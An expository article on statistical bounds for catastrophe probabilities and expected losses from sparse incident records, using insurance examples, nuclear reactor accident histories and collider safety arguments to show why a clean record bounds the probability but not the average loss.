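# Bounding the Probability of a Catastrophe and Estimating Its Expected Loss from Sparse Incident Records

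## How does the probability of a catastrophe differ from its expected loss?

The probability of a catastrophe is the chance that a harmful event will exceed a stated size. The expected loss is the average harm, with each possible size weighted by its probability. Unlike the probability, the expected loss depends on how far events exceed the stated size. Actuaries compute both for hurricanes, earthquakes and terrorism, and *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) gives the standard definitions. People outside insurance confuse the two more easily. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues attribute their dispute with the psychologist Philip Tetlock over forecasts of pandemics and wars to this confusion.

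### A record of 200 incidents

An invented record lists the number of deaths in each of 200 incidents, none above 1,000. We assume that the incidents are independent and that the same probabilities govern all of them. The loss from an incident, $X$, is a nonnegative measure of its harm, here the number of deaths. The threshold, $K$, is the loss above which an incident counts as a catastrophe, here 1,000 deaths. An analyst has to fix $K$ before looking at the data, because a threshold set just above the largest recorded loss guarantees that the record contains no catastrophes.

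Real records can be about as short. D'Arcy's *Casualty Catastrophe Analytics* describes one that the consulting firm Towers Watson compiled of liability disasters such as asbestos and pollution. It covers about 300 events over 50 years, with losses of almost 550 billion dollars, or roughly 1.8 billion per event. Asbestos was the largest at 71 billion, 13% of the total. The rating agency A.M. Best has since put the asbestos loss at 85 billion. That revision raises the average loss per event by nearly 50 million dollars, but the record still contains only one event above 70 billion.

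### The exceedance curve

The distribution function $F(x)$ is the probability that a loss is $x$ or less. For catastrophes its complement is handier:

$$S(x) = 1 - F(x) = P(X > x).$$

This is the exceedance probability at $x$, and its graph is the exceedance curve. The curve starts at or below 1, never rises, and approaches zero as $x$ grows. If 20 of the 200 incidents had killed more than 100 people, the natural estimate of the exceedance probability at 100 deaths would be 0.10. The same method gives an estimate of zero at 1,000 deaths and above.

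*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* gives an example in which at most one hurricane can strike in a year. The annual probability and loss are 0.003 and 15 million for a category 5 storm, 0.006 and 8 million for category 4, 0.011 and 5 million for category 3, 0.030 and 3 million for category 2, and 0.040 and 1 million for category 1. The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability, which is 278,000 a year.

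Reading the curve from a probability to a loss gives a quantile. In this example, the smallest loss that a year has at most a 1% chance of exceeding is 5 million, because only the two strongest storm categories cost more, and their combined probability is 0.009. If a category 5 storm cost 150 million instead of 15 million, the quantile and the probability of exceeding it would stay the same, but the expected loss would rise from 278,000 to 683,000.

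### What 95% confidence means

A record shows only the share of past incidents above the threshold, which can differ from the exceedance probability. In the running record that share is zero, but with a true probability of 0.5% per incident, 200 incidents would still pass without a catastrophe more than a third of the time. Statisticians therefore compute an upper confidence bound from the data, using a fixed rule that gives a number below the true value at most a stated share of the time, here 5%. For the running record, the bound on the probability of exceeding 1,000 deaths is just under 1.5%.

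The 95% describes how reliably the rule gives a bound at or above the true probability. If a thousand observers each collected their own 200 incidents from the same source and applied the rule, on average no more than 50 of them would get a bound below the truth. This does not mean that the true probability has a 95% chance of lying below 1.5%. The true probability is a fixed number, and saying how likely it is to lie in some range requires a belief about it from before the data came in. Nor does the 95% mean that one in twenty future incidents will kill more than 1,000 people. The guarantee covers only chance variation in the sample, and it no longer holds if incidents come in clusters, if record-keepers missed some, or if the source of the incidents has changed.

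### The expected loss as an area

An incident that kills three people has a loss greater than 0, greater than 1 and greater than 2, but not greater than 3. Counting the whole numbers, from zero up, that a loss exceeds therefore gives back the loss. Averaging that count over all possible incidents turns each "greater than $k$" into a probability:

$$E(X) = S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + \dots$$

Each term is the area of a bar one death wide and as tall as the exceedance curve at that point, so the expected loss equals the area under the curve. For losses that need not be whole numbers an integral replaces the sum:

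$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty S(x)\,dx.$$

The hurricane example confirms it. Its curve is a staircase, and the areas under the steps add up to the same 278,000.

| Stretch of losses | Height of the curve | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 million | 0.090 | 90,000 |
| 1 to 3 million | 0.050 | 100,000 |
| 3 to 5 million | 0.020 | 40,000 |
| 5 to 8 million | 0.009 | 27,000 |
| 8 to 15 million | 0.003 | 21,000 |

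A vertical cut at the threshold divides the area in two:

$$E(X) = \int_0^K S(x)\,dx + \int_K^\infty S(x)\,dx.$$

The area to the left of $K$ is the limited expected loss, the average when every loss above $K$ counts as exactly $K$. It cannot exceed $K$. The area to the right is the tail contribution, the average amount by which losses exceed $K$, with losses at or below $K$ counted as zero.

Insurance policies with a limit split the expected loss in the same way. The textbook section *Policy limits* describes a contract under which the insurer pays each loss in full up to the limit and pays only the limit on anything larger. The insurer's average payment is the limited expected loss, and someone else bears the tail contribution. In the hurricane example, an insurer with a limit of 5 million pays 230,000 a year on average. The remaining 48,000, about 17% of the expected loss, comes from storms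 that strike in fewer than one year in a hundred.

Taleb and colleagues use a slightly different quantity, $G_K$, which is the average when losses above $K$ count in full and all others count as zero. It equals $K \cdot S(K)$ plus the tail contribution. A forecaster who multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the damage at the threshold gets $K \cdot S(K)$, which is already part of the limited expected loss. Taleb and colleagues point out that the tail contribution can be much larger than $K \cdot S(K)$.

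The probability of a catastrophe and the tail contribution can move in opposite directions. If a 1% chance of 2,000 deaths is replaced with a 0.1% chance of 200,000, the probability of passing 1,000 deaths falls tenfold, but the tail contribution rises from 10 deaths per incident to 199. Anyone choosing between two such risks has to decide which measure to minimise. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (2025), which deals with picking the least risky of several alternatives from samples of their losses, defines the tail probability and the expected excess loss as separate criteria.

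### Equal probabilities, unequal averages

In the simplest catastrophe model, a loss of fixed size $M$ occurs with probability $p$, and otherwise there is no loss. *Coherent risk from finite models* (2026) uses this model as a test case. The expected loss is $M \times p$, so doubling $M$ doubles the expected loss but does not change $p$.

Adding small incidents as a third outcome brings the model closer to the running record. An incident now kills nobody with probability 0.895, kills 50 people with probability 0.1, and becomes a catastrophe with probability 0.005. A catastrophe kills 2,000 people in the mild version and 2,999,000 in the severe version.

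| | Mild version | Severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than 1,000 deaths | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Limited expected loss (deaths) | 10 | 10 |
| Tail contribution (deaths) | 5 | 14,990 |
| Expected loss (deaths) | 15 | 15,000 |

The expected losses differ by a factor of exactly 1,000, and all of the difference comes from the tail contribution. Below the threshold, the two exceedance curves coincide. Beyond it, both have a height of 0.005, but one drops to zero at 2,000 deaths while the other extends to almost three million. Any given set of 200 losses without a catastrophe is equally probable under both versions, so such a record provides no statistical reason to prefer one version to the other.

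### Per incident and per year

The figures so far describe the loss from a single incident, but budgets, premiums and regulations usually use annual figures. The expected loss per year is the incident rate times the average loss per incident. If the 200 incidents had accumulated over 20 years, the rate would be 10 a year, and the expected loss would be 150 deaths a year in the mild version of the example and 150,000 in the severe one.

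Probabilities convert from per-incident to yearly figures differently than expected losses do. If each incident has a 0.5% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of ten incidents in a year passes it is $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or about 4.9%. Actuaries often quote the reciprocal of that yearly figure as a return period, here a little over 20 years. Estimates of 0.5% per incident and 4.9% per year may thus describe the same risk, so a percentage is of little use without its unit.

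*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* distinguishes the yearly exceedance curve for the largest single loss from the curve for the year's total loss. Only the area under the curve for the total equals the incident rate times the average loss. The article's hurricane example shows the difference by accident. The example allows at most one storm a year, but its printed exceedance column is calculated by multiplying the chances that each category of storm does not strike, as if several could strike in one year. The area under that curve is about 274,000, which would be the expected size of the year's largest loss if the storms struck independently. The expected total would be about 4,000 higher because it would include the smaller storms in years with more than one. For the deadliest American cyclones from 1851 to 2010, the article's two curves nearly coincide because few years had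 more than one such storm.

The threshold for counting an incident also affects the figures. That list of cyclones starts at 25 deaths on the mainland, and its deadliest entry, the Galveston hurricane of 1900, killed at least 8,000 people. D'Arcy counts a liability disaster as a catastrophe only if insured losses reach 100 million dollars. Raising the threshold lowers the incident rate and raises the average loss per incident. If the excluded incidents did no harm, the yearly expected loss stays the same, but the exceedance probability per incident still goes up. Per-incident figures from records with different thresholds are therefore not comparable.

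Analysts nearly always estimate the rate of losses separately from their severity, meaning the size of each loss. Amin's *Modeling Loss Severity* describes the traditional method, which fits one distribution to the number of losses and another to their sizes, then combines them into a distribution of the total. The Towers Watson model of liability disasters follows this method for each type of loss and then simulates future events.

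In *Frequency and Severity Models*, Frees gives several reasons for modeling the frequency of claims separately from their severity. The two have different causes, and the same cause can push them in opposite directions. Dense city traffic, for example, makes car accidents more frequent but less severe than on open country roads. The rate of claims grows with exposure, such as the number of cars or the length of time insured, whereas the size of a single claim is conventionally treated as independent of exposure. Insurers also tend to keep the two kinds of data in separate files, and they report counts with less room for error than amounts, since an "amount" may mean what the insurer has paid or what it expects to owe.

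Multiplying the incident rate by the average severity assumes that the number of incidents in a year is unrelated to their severity. If years with more incidents also tend to have worse ones, the product of the two averages is too low. Frees avoids this assumption by modelling severity conditionally on the number of incidents.

Another reason to keep the incident rate and the average loss separate is that a sparse record leaves them unequally uncertain. Under the Poisson model, which is standard for independent arrivals, a count of 200 has a standard deviation of about 14, so the estimated rate of 10 a year has a standard error of about 7%. No comparable margin applies to the average loss. The record limits the height of the exceedance curve beyond 1,000 deaths, because 200 incidents without a catastrophe would be very unlikely if catastrophes were common. It does not limit how far the curve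 extends toward larger losses, and the expected loss depends on both the curve's height and its extent.

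## How tightly can an incident record bound the probability of a catastrophe?

A clean record of 200 incidents puts the upper confidence bound on the probability of exceeding 1,000 deaths at just under 1.5%. To see where that figure comes from, call the unknown probability $p$. The chance that 200 independent incidents all stay at or below the threshold is $(1-p)^{200}$, which is 13% if $p$ is 1% and 1.8% if $p$ is 2%. The bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance equals 5%. For $n$ incidents,

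$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With $n = 200$ the result is 1.487%.

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) derives it by testing every candidate value of $p$ against the observed count and keeping those not rejected at the 5% level. The bound is lowest, at 1.487%, when the record is clean, so it can fall below the true probability only if that probability is higher than 1.487%, and then it does so at most 5% of the time.

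No rule that uses only the count of catastrophes can give a tighter upper bound for a record with no catastrophes and keep the same guarantee. Suppose a rule gave a bound of 1% after 200 incidents without a catastrophe. If the true probability were 1.2%, about 9% of 200-incident records would contain no catastrophes, and the rule's bound would be too low for all of them.

For large $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, avoids computing the root and gives a bound of 1.5% for 200 incidents. Scholz considers it accurate enough from about 100 trials on.

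The bound rises slowly as the required confidence increases. It is 2.3% at 99% confidence and 3.4% at 99.9%, so cutting the failure rate from one in twenty to one in a thousand little more than doubles the bound. One common practice is to pretend that the first catastrophe will come on the very next trial and estimate $p$ as $1/(n+1)$, here 0.5%. Scholz shows that this estimate is an upper bound with only about 63% confidence.

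### A few catastrophes

If the record contains $x$ incidents above the threshold, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $x$ or fewer would occur 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This has a closed-form solution only in special cases, but any statistical package can solve it as a quantile of the beta distribution. The results for 200 incidents are as follows.

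| Incidents above the threshold | Observed share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.49% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.35% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.11% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 3.83% |
| 20 | 10% | 14.2% |

The last row would apply if the threshold were lowered to 100 deaths and 20 of the 200 incidents exceeded it. The bound is then only 1.4 times the observed share, compared with nearly five times for a single catastrophe. The estimate's relative precision depends mostly on the number of exceedances and much less on the number of incidents. In one of Scholz's worked examples, 12 events in 1,600 trials give a bound of 1.21%, which is 1.6 times the observed share of 0.75%.

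### Bounds per year

Sometimes nobody has counted the harmless or minor incidents, so the only known denominator is a length of time. If catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance of none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$ under the Poisson model. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound of about $3/T$ on the rate.

If the 200 incidents occurred over 20 years, the bound is 3/20, or 0.15 catastrophes a year, which is one every six to seven years. Multiplying the per-incident bound by ten incidents a year gives almost the same figure. If the period included one, two or three catastrophes, the 3 in the numerator would become 4.74, 6.30 or 7.75.

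If clerks lost the records of half the minor incidents, the per-incident calculation would use too small an $n$. The yearly calculation would not change, because it uses only the number of catastrophes and the length of the period.

### A bound on the whole curve

The Clopper–Pearson bound concerns one threshold. An analyst who wants to read the exceedance curve at 100, 300 and 1,000 deaths, or wherever else seems interesting afterwards, needs a margin that holds at all of these points at once. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that such a margin exists, but they left a constant in their inequality unspecified. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the constant is 1 for errors in one direction. If $\hat S(x)$ is the share of recorded losses above $x$, then

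$$P\left(S(x) > \hat S(x) + \varepsilon \ \text{for some } x\right) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the right-hand side is at most one half. Setting it to 5% with $n = 200$ gives $\varepsilon = 0.0865$. With 95% confidence, then, the true curve nowhere rises more than 8.7 percentage points above the observed one.

The constant is 2 when the band covers errors in both directions, and the margin for 200 incidents widens to 9.6 percentage points on either side. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses this two-sided band to bound quantiles and averages over the worst cases. Neither constant can be lowered. Dudley (2011) explains why for the two-sided constant in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*. In large samples, the error of the observed curve behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random path tied to zero at both ends, and the chance that such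 a path strays beyond a large distance $u$ approaches $2e^{-2u^2}$.

The inequality holds for any distribution of losses, however heavy its tail, because it involves only counts. Whether an incident killed 1,001 people or ten million, it adds one to the number above the threshold. Stretching the scale of losses, for instance by squaring each loss, moves the thresholds but does not change the curve's heights.

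*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) shows this by starting with a threshold above all 200 losses and gradually lowering it. If 150 losses lie below 80 deaths, each of them has probability $F(60)/F(80)$ of also lying below 60 deaths, independently of the others. The number that remain is therefore binomial at every step, whatever the shape of $F$. From these counts, Reeve builds a quantity that behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. Its expected value is always 1, and it grows when the observed curve strays too far from the true one. By a theorem of Doob's, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. Because this limits the highest value the quantity reaches as the threshold falls, it gives a bound that holds at all thresholds together.

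At 1,000 deaths, the band's upper limit on the exceedance probability is 8.7%, almost six times the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1.49%. Most of the difference arises because the band has the same width at every threshold. Chance variation in an observed share is largest when the true share is one half. With 200 incidents, its standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points at that share, compared with 0.9 points when the true share is 1.5%. A constant margin wide enough for the middle of the curve is therefore far too wide for the tail. Requiring the band to hold at all thresholds at once adds less width. In the middle of the curve, a bound for a single threshold would need a margin of about 5.8 points, compared with the band's 8.7. Shrinking the band's margin to 1.49 points would take about 6,800 incidents.

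Reeve also proves a local version, in which the analyst chooses a range of losses beforehand and the margin adapts to the height of the curve on that range. Applied to losses of 1,000 deaths or more, with none recorded, it gives 1.487% again, so the looseness in the tail comes from the uniform band, not from doing without a model. A version that adapts along the whole curve at once needs an extra logarithmic factor. Reeve removes Massart's condition that the failure probability be at most one half, which settles a conjecture from 1958 but makes no difference at 5%. Reeve also sharpens the inequality itself slightly, lowering the failure probability for 200 incidents from 5% to 4.98%.

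Massart's proof is long and technical. Le Boudec (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart Inequality*, proves the same inequality using a fair game played in discrete steps and a standard minimax theorem. This proof is easier to check and does not change the bound.

The band is flat beyond the largest recorded loss, with an upper edge of 8.7% at both 1,000 deaths and a billion. Making the curve fall in that range requires fitting a model, and using the band to bound the average loss requires assuming a maximum possible loss.

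### Small absolute error, large relative error

If the 1.487% bound holds, it overstates the true probability by at most 1.487 percentage points, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But if the true probability is one in a million, the bound is almost 15,000 times too high, and we could not tell this from the 200 incidents.

Under the rule of three, the bound tightens slowly as trials accumulate. Scholz notes that a bound of 0.001 requires 3,000 trials in which one has to "hope for the best, namely 0 events". A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million, or 300,000 years of records at ten incidents a year. Those trials must all pass without a catastrophe, which is likely only if the true probability is well under one in a million. At exactly one in a million, it would happen only 5% of the time, and for an even chance the true probability must be about one in 4.3 million. The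 uniform band would require 1.5 trillion trials for a margin of one in a million.

People who cite short clean records tend to overlook this arithmetic. The Reactor Safety Study, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the US nuclear regulator in 1975, called it significant that some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) had passed without fuel melting. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of 1.5% per reactor-year on the frequency of melting, which is 300 times the study's own estimate of one in 20,000.

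Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, draws attention to this remark and finds the same reasoning in India, where the prime minister said in 2011 that the country's reactors had an impeccable safety record over 335 reactor-years. By the time of Raju's paper, India had reached 394 reactor-years without a major accident, which implies with 95% confidence that the frequency of such accidents is below about one in 130 per reactor-year. Using Bayesian methods, Raju estimates that there is only about a one-in-three chance that the Indian frequency is below one in 1,000 per reactor-year.

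### The reactor record

Nuclear power is a good test of these bounds because its engineers publish very small accident probabilities and the world's reactors have run long enough to check some of them. These probabilities come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the results. The Reactor Safety Study used this method to estimate a median frequency of 5 reactor core melts per 100,000 reactor-years. The core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 came after only about 700 reactor-years of operation by light-water reactors, the type the study covered. At the median frequency, the chance of a core melt that early was 3 to 4%.

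*Science and Its Limits*, a chapter published by the National Academies, uses the years after that accident to set an upper limit on the frequency of core melts. Light-water reactors had by then run for another 1,500 reactor-years without one. If the frequency were one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a run would have been $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, so the chapter concludes with 78% confidence that the frequency is lower. At 95% confidence, the same record gives a higher upper limit of one per 500 reactor-years. The chapter projects that if some 500 reactors ran without another core melt until 2000, the 95% limit would fall to one per 3,000.

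The count begins just after the Three Mile Island accident. Including the accident and the 700 reactor-years before it gives a record of one core melt in 2,200 reactor-years. The 95% upper bound on the frequency changes little, from one in 500 to one in 464 per reactor-year, but the confidence that the frequency is below one in 1,000 drops from 78% to about 65%. Rasmussen thought that his estimate might be ten times too low, which would make the frequency one in 2,000. The chapter claims about 50% confidence that the frequency is no higher than that, but the full record supports only 30%.

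Raju compares a longer record with the claims of later designers. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight accidents with significant melting of fuel: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is one accident per 1,906 reactor-years, a far higher rate than the designers claimed.

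| Reactor | Claimed core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| EPR (Areva) | 7.08 in 10 million | 0.011 |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 5.09 in 10 million | 0.008 |
| VVER at Kudankulam (Rosatom) | 1 in 10 million | 0.0015 |

If every reactor in the record had been as safe as the EPR is supposed to be, the Poisson model would put the chance of eight or more accidents at about 5 in $10^{21}$. Raju also starts from a flat prior on the accident frequency and calculates the probability, given the record, that the true frequency is as low as claimed. That probability is similarly tiny for all three designs. A simple lower confidence bound also contradicts the claim for the EPR, since eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years put the frequency above one in 3,800 reactor-years with 95% confidence, about 370 times the EPR figure.

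The designers' figures are for new designs, while the accidents happened in old ones. To allow for this, Raju uses a model in which the accident frequency falls exponentially as the industry gains experience, and still finds the designers' figures extremely improbable. But the model allows the frequency to fall by a factor of at most 50 since the start of commercial nuclear power, and the EPR's figure is more than 700 times lower than the historical average. The model's assumptions therefore rule out an improvement as large as the designers claim. Raju notes that the choice of limit affects the numbers and invites readers to try others. A second test, which assumes that French reactors are twice as safe as the rest, has the same weakness.

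The record does refute any claim that reactors in general have been that safe, but it provides almost no evidence for or against such a claim about a design that has hardly run. Confirming the EPR's figure with 95% confidence would take more than 4 million reactor-years without core damage. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database (IAEA, 2026) listed 417 reactors in operation in July 2026. With that many reactors running, the test would take about 10,000 years.

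Roughly 415 reactors have run in each year since 2012, bringing the cumulative total to about 20,600 reactor-years by the end of 2025. If no further core has melted, the observed frequency is now one melt in about 2,600 reactor-years, and the 95% upper bound is one in about 1,400. An advocate who counted only from the end of 2012 could claim about 5,400 reactor-years without a melt and an upper bound of one in 1,800.

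### What the bounds assume

The reactor record also shows where the assumptions behind these calculations can fail. The most consequential assumption is that accidents are independent, but at Fukushima one tsunami led to three meltdowns. Raju counts them separately because each of the three reactors contributes its own reactor-years to the denominator. For the models with constant and with improving safety, Raju also repeats the calculation with Fukushima as a single accident, which leaves six accidents in all. The claimed frequencies fail under either count, but the choice affects the margin of error because three meltdowns with a common cause carry less information than three independent ones.

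If the 200 incidents in the running record came in 40 groups of five, and all five incidents in a group had the same outcome, the record would contain only 40 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 1.5% to 7.2%. A reader could not detect this grouping from a record with no catastrophes.

Wrongly assuming independence causes even larger errors when analysts multiply the probabilities of component failures. Raju gives the example of Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator independently had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail together would be about one in 100 billion.

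When conditions change, it is easier to bound the probability for past incidents than for the next one. If the incidents are independent but have different probabilities of passing the threshold, a clean record is at most as likely as it would be if they all had the average probability. The 1.487% bound therefore still holds for the average over the 200 incidents. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (2024) deals with the corresponding problem for the whole curve. But a decision depends on the probability for the next incident. If a new technology came into use after the first 150 incidents, only the last 50 are informative about the next one, and they support a bound of 5.8%. Deciding which past incidents still count requires an argument from outside the data.

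Missing reports can push the bound in either direction. If record-keepers overlook minor incidents, the true number of trials was larger than 200 and the per-incident bound is higher than necessary. Overlooked catastrophes make the bound too low, and if only half of them are recorded, the bound on their true probability doubles to 3%. Even events of this size can go unnoticed. After finding that the IAEA kept no comprehensive list of core-damage accidents, Raju had to rely on one that two researchers had compiled from scattered sources. One reference for the 1989 Greifswald accident is a 1990 article titled "Near core meltdown covered up in GDR". Raju also describes the choice of which accidents to include as somewhat subjective. The researchers' list has 25 entries, of which eight remain after Raju leaves out experimental facilities and accidents without significant melting.

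Fixing the threshold in advance matters less for a clean record than for others. Suppose an analyst sets the threshold at the largest of the 200 losses. The probability of exceeding it is above 1.487% only if all 200 losses fell below the level that a loss has a 1.487% probability of exceeding, and the chance of that is again 5%. The bound stays valid, although it applies to a loss size determined by chance. The time since the last accident can also be used to calculate a valid bound, as long as the analyst would have used it whatever the record looked like.

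The guarantee fails when an analyst calculates several bounds and reports the lowest. For example, an analyst who calculates one bound from the full record and another from the years since the last accident, then publishes the lower one, can be wrong up to 10% of the time. Searching through many thresholds causes the same problem. The wider band fully solves that second problem, because it covers every threshold the analyst might choose.

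### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since nobody can wait for 3 million clean trials, estimates of one in a million or less nearly always rest on theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate is conditional on the argument behind it. Let $C$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

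A safety report supplies only $P(C \mid A)$, the probability of a catastrophe $C$ given that the report's argument $A$ is sound. In one example, this probability is one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and practically all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

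Ord and colleagues collect some evidence on how often arguments are flawed. An analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, most of them in rounding or copying. None of these rates comes from safety reports on catastrophic risks, whose authors may well be more careful, but their error rate would have to be many orders of magnitude lower before a reported probability of one in a billion could be taken at face value.

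Failures of this kind have happened in physics when the stakes were high. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction of lithium-7. Raju cites a more recent case from engineering. Boeing estimated that the batteries in its 787 would emit smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice in the first 52,000 hours.

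Ord and colleagues' main test case is the safety of particle colliders. In 1999 physicists calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing strange matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. One step did prove to be wrong, because the argument relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years. Six years later Tegmark and Bostrom objected that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's own survival is not sufficient evidence of safety. This is the most extreme form of incomplete reporting, since the catastrophe would also have removed whoever keeps the record. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation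 gave a bound of one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger, but by then the collider had run for five years with a faulty safety argument.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities, but not for one in a billion, because the true risk can be only slightly lower than that but could be much higher. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that when no mechanism for a disaster is known, dropping the pencil and holding it are equally suspect, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate in the example rises from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

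The weak point is $P(C \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The authors admit there is little basis for any value, and the risk from a failed argument is proportional to it. Had they chosen one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been 2 in a billion, about twice the reported figure. The formula therefore shows that an estimate far below the error rate of arguments needs a reason to think the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were wrong. It does not establish that the risk is one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes this point about the Large Hadron Collider, for which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had cited probabilities below $10^{-40}$.

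Very small probabilities can be estimated reliably when the mechanism is simple and known. As Ord and colleagues remark, nobody could run a lottery without reliable figures below one in a million. For other mechanisms, they recommend several independent arguments for safety, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. The later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider takes this approach. It argues that tiny black holes would decay at once, that any which did not decay would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

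A one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed hardly matters when the probability is 1.5%, and this is an advantage of crude bounds from short records. With a record of 3 million clean incidents, a small chance that someone had concealed a catastrophe could be larger than the bound. Incident data can still help to check theoretical estimates, since a model that predicts catastrophes usually predicts smaller accidents too. Ord and colleagues suggest comparing those predictions with observed frequencies, because small accidents are common enough to count.

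## Why does the same record put no upper limit on the expected loss?

Suppose that losses follow some distribution $F$, and then change it slightly. With probability 0.0005, an incident now kills 8 billion people, roughly the whole population of the world. Otherwise it follows $F$ as before. The new distribution is

$$G = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_L, \quad \varepsilon = 0.0005, \quad L = 8 \text{ billion},$$

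where $\delta_L$ stands for a loss that always equals $L$. Statisticians call $G$ a contaminated version of $F$.

The two distribution functions differ by at most 0.0005 at any threshold. A record of 200 incidents from $G$ has a probability of $0.9995^{200}$, or about 90%, of not including the new outcome, and nothing in such a record can distinguish $G$ from $F$. Yet the mean of $G$ is about 4 million deaths higher, because the change adds a strip under the exceedance curve 0.0005 high and 8 billion deaths long, with an area of 4 million.

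The bound on the probability of a catastrophe still holds after this change. If losses under $F$ never exceed 1,000 deaths, losses under $G$ exceed that threshold with probability 0.05%, far below the upper bound of 1.487%. Ruling out a probability of 0.05% with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 incidents without the new outcome. But if the outcome were ten times rarer, it would still add 400,000 deaths to the mean, and there would be a 74% chance that it did not occur in 6,000 incidents.

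### Close distributions with distant means

The example works because the mean is a discontinuous function of the distribution. Suppose the added outcome has probability $1/k$ and kills $k^2$ people. As $k$ grows, the contaminated distribution approaches $F$ at every threshold, but its mean grows without limit.

| Probability of the added outcome | Deaths it causes | Chance that 200 incidents miss it | Approximate rise in the mean |
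|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 13% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 82% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 98% | 10,000 |

If the outcome killed $1{,}000k$ people instead, the distributions would still converge to $F$, but their means would all stay about 1,000 deaths above the mean of $F$.

Convergence in distribution, the usual notion of closeness in statistics, requires only that the averages of bounded continuous functions of the loss converge. The limited expected loss counts every loss above $K$ as $K$, so it is such an average and converges. The loss has no bound, so the expected loss need not converge.

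For nonnegative losses, the means of a converging sequence of distributions can stay above the mean of the limit, as in the example, but they cannot stay below it by a fixed amount. The limited expected loss rises toward the mean as $K$ rises, so if the limit has a large mean, some finite $K$ already captures most of it. Distributions close to the limit have nearly the same limited expected loss at that $K$, so their means must also be large. This property of the mean is called lower semicontinuity.

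### Exceedance probabilities and quantiles

If two exceedance curves differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, their probabilities of exceeding 1,000 deaths also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Convergence in distribution is a weaker condition because it also allows every loss to shift a little. It guarantees that the exceedance probability at $K$ converges to its value in the limit only if the limiting distribution puts no probability on exactly $K$. For example, if every incident costs $1{,}000 + 1/k$ dollars, the probability of exceeding 1,000 dollars is 1 for every $k$ but 0 in the limit.

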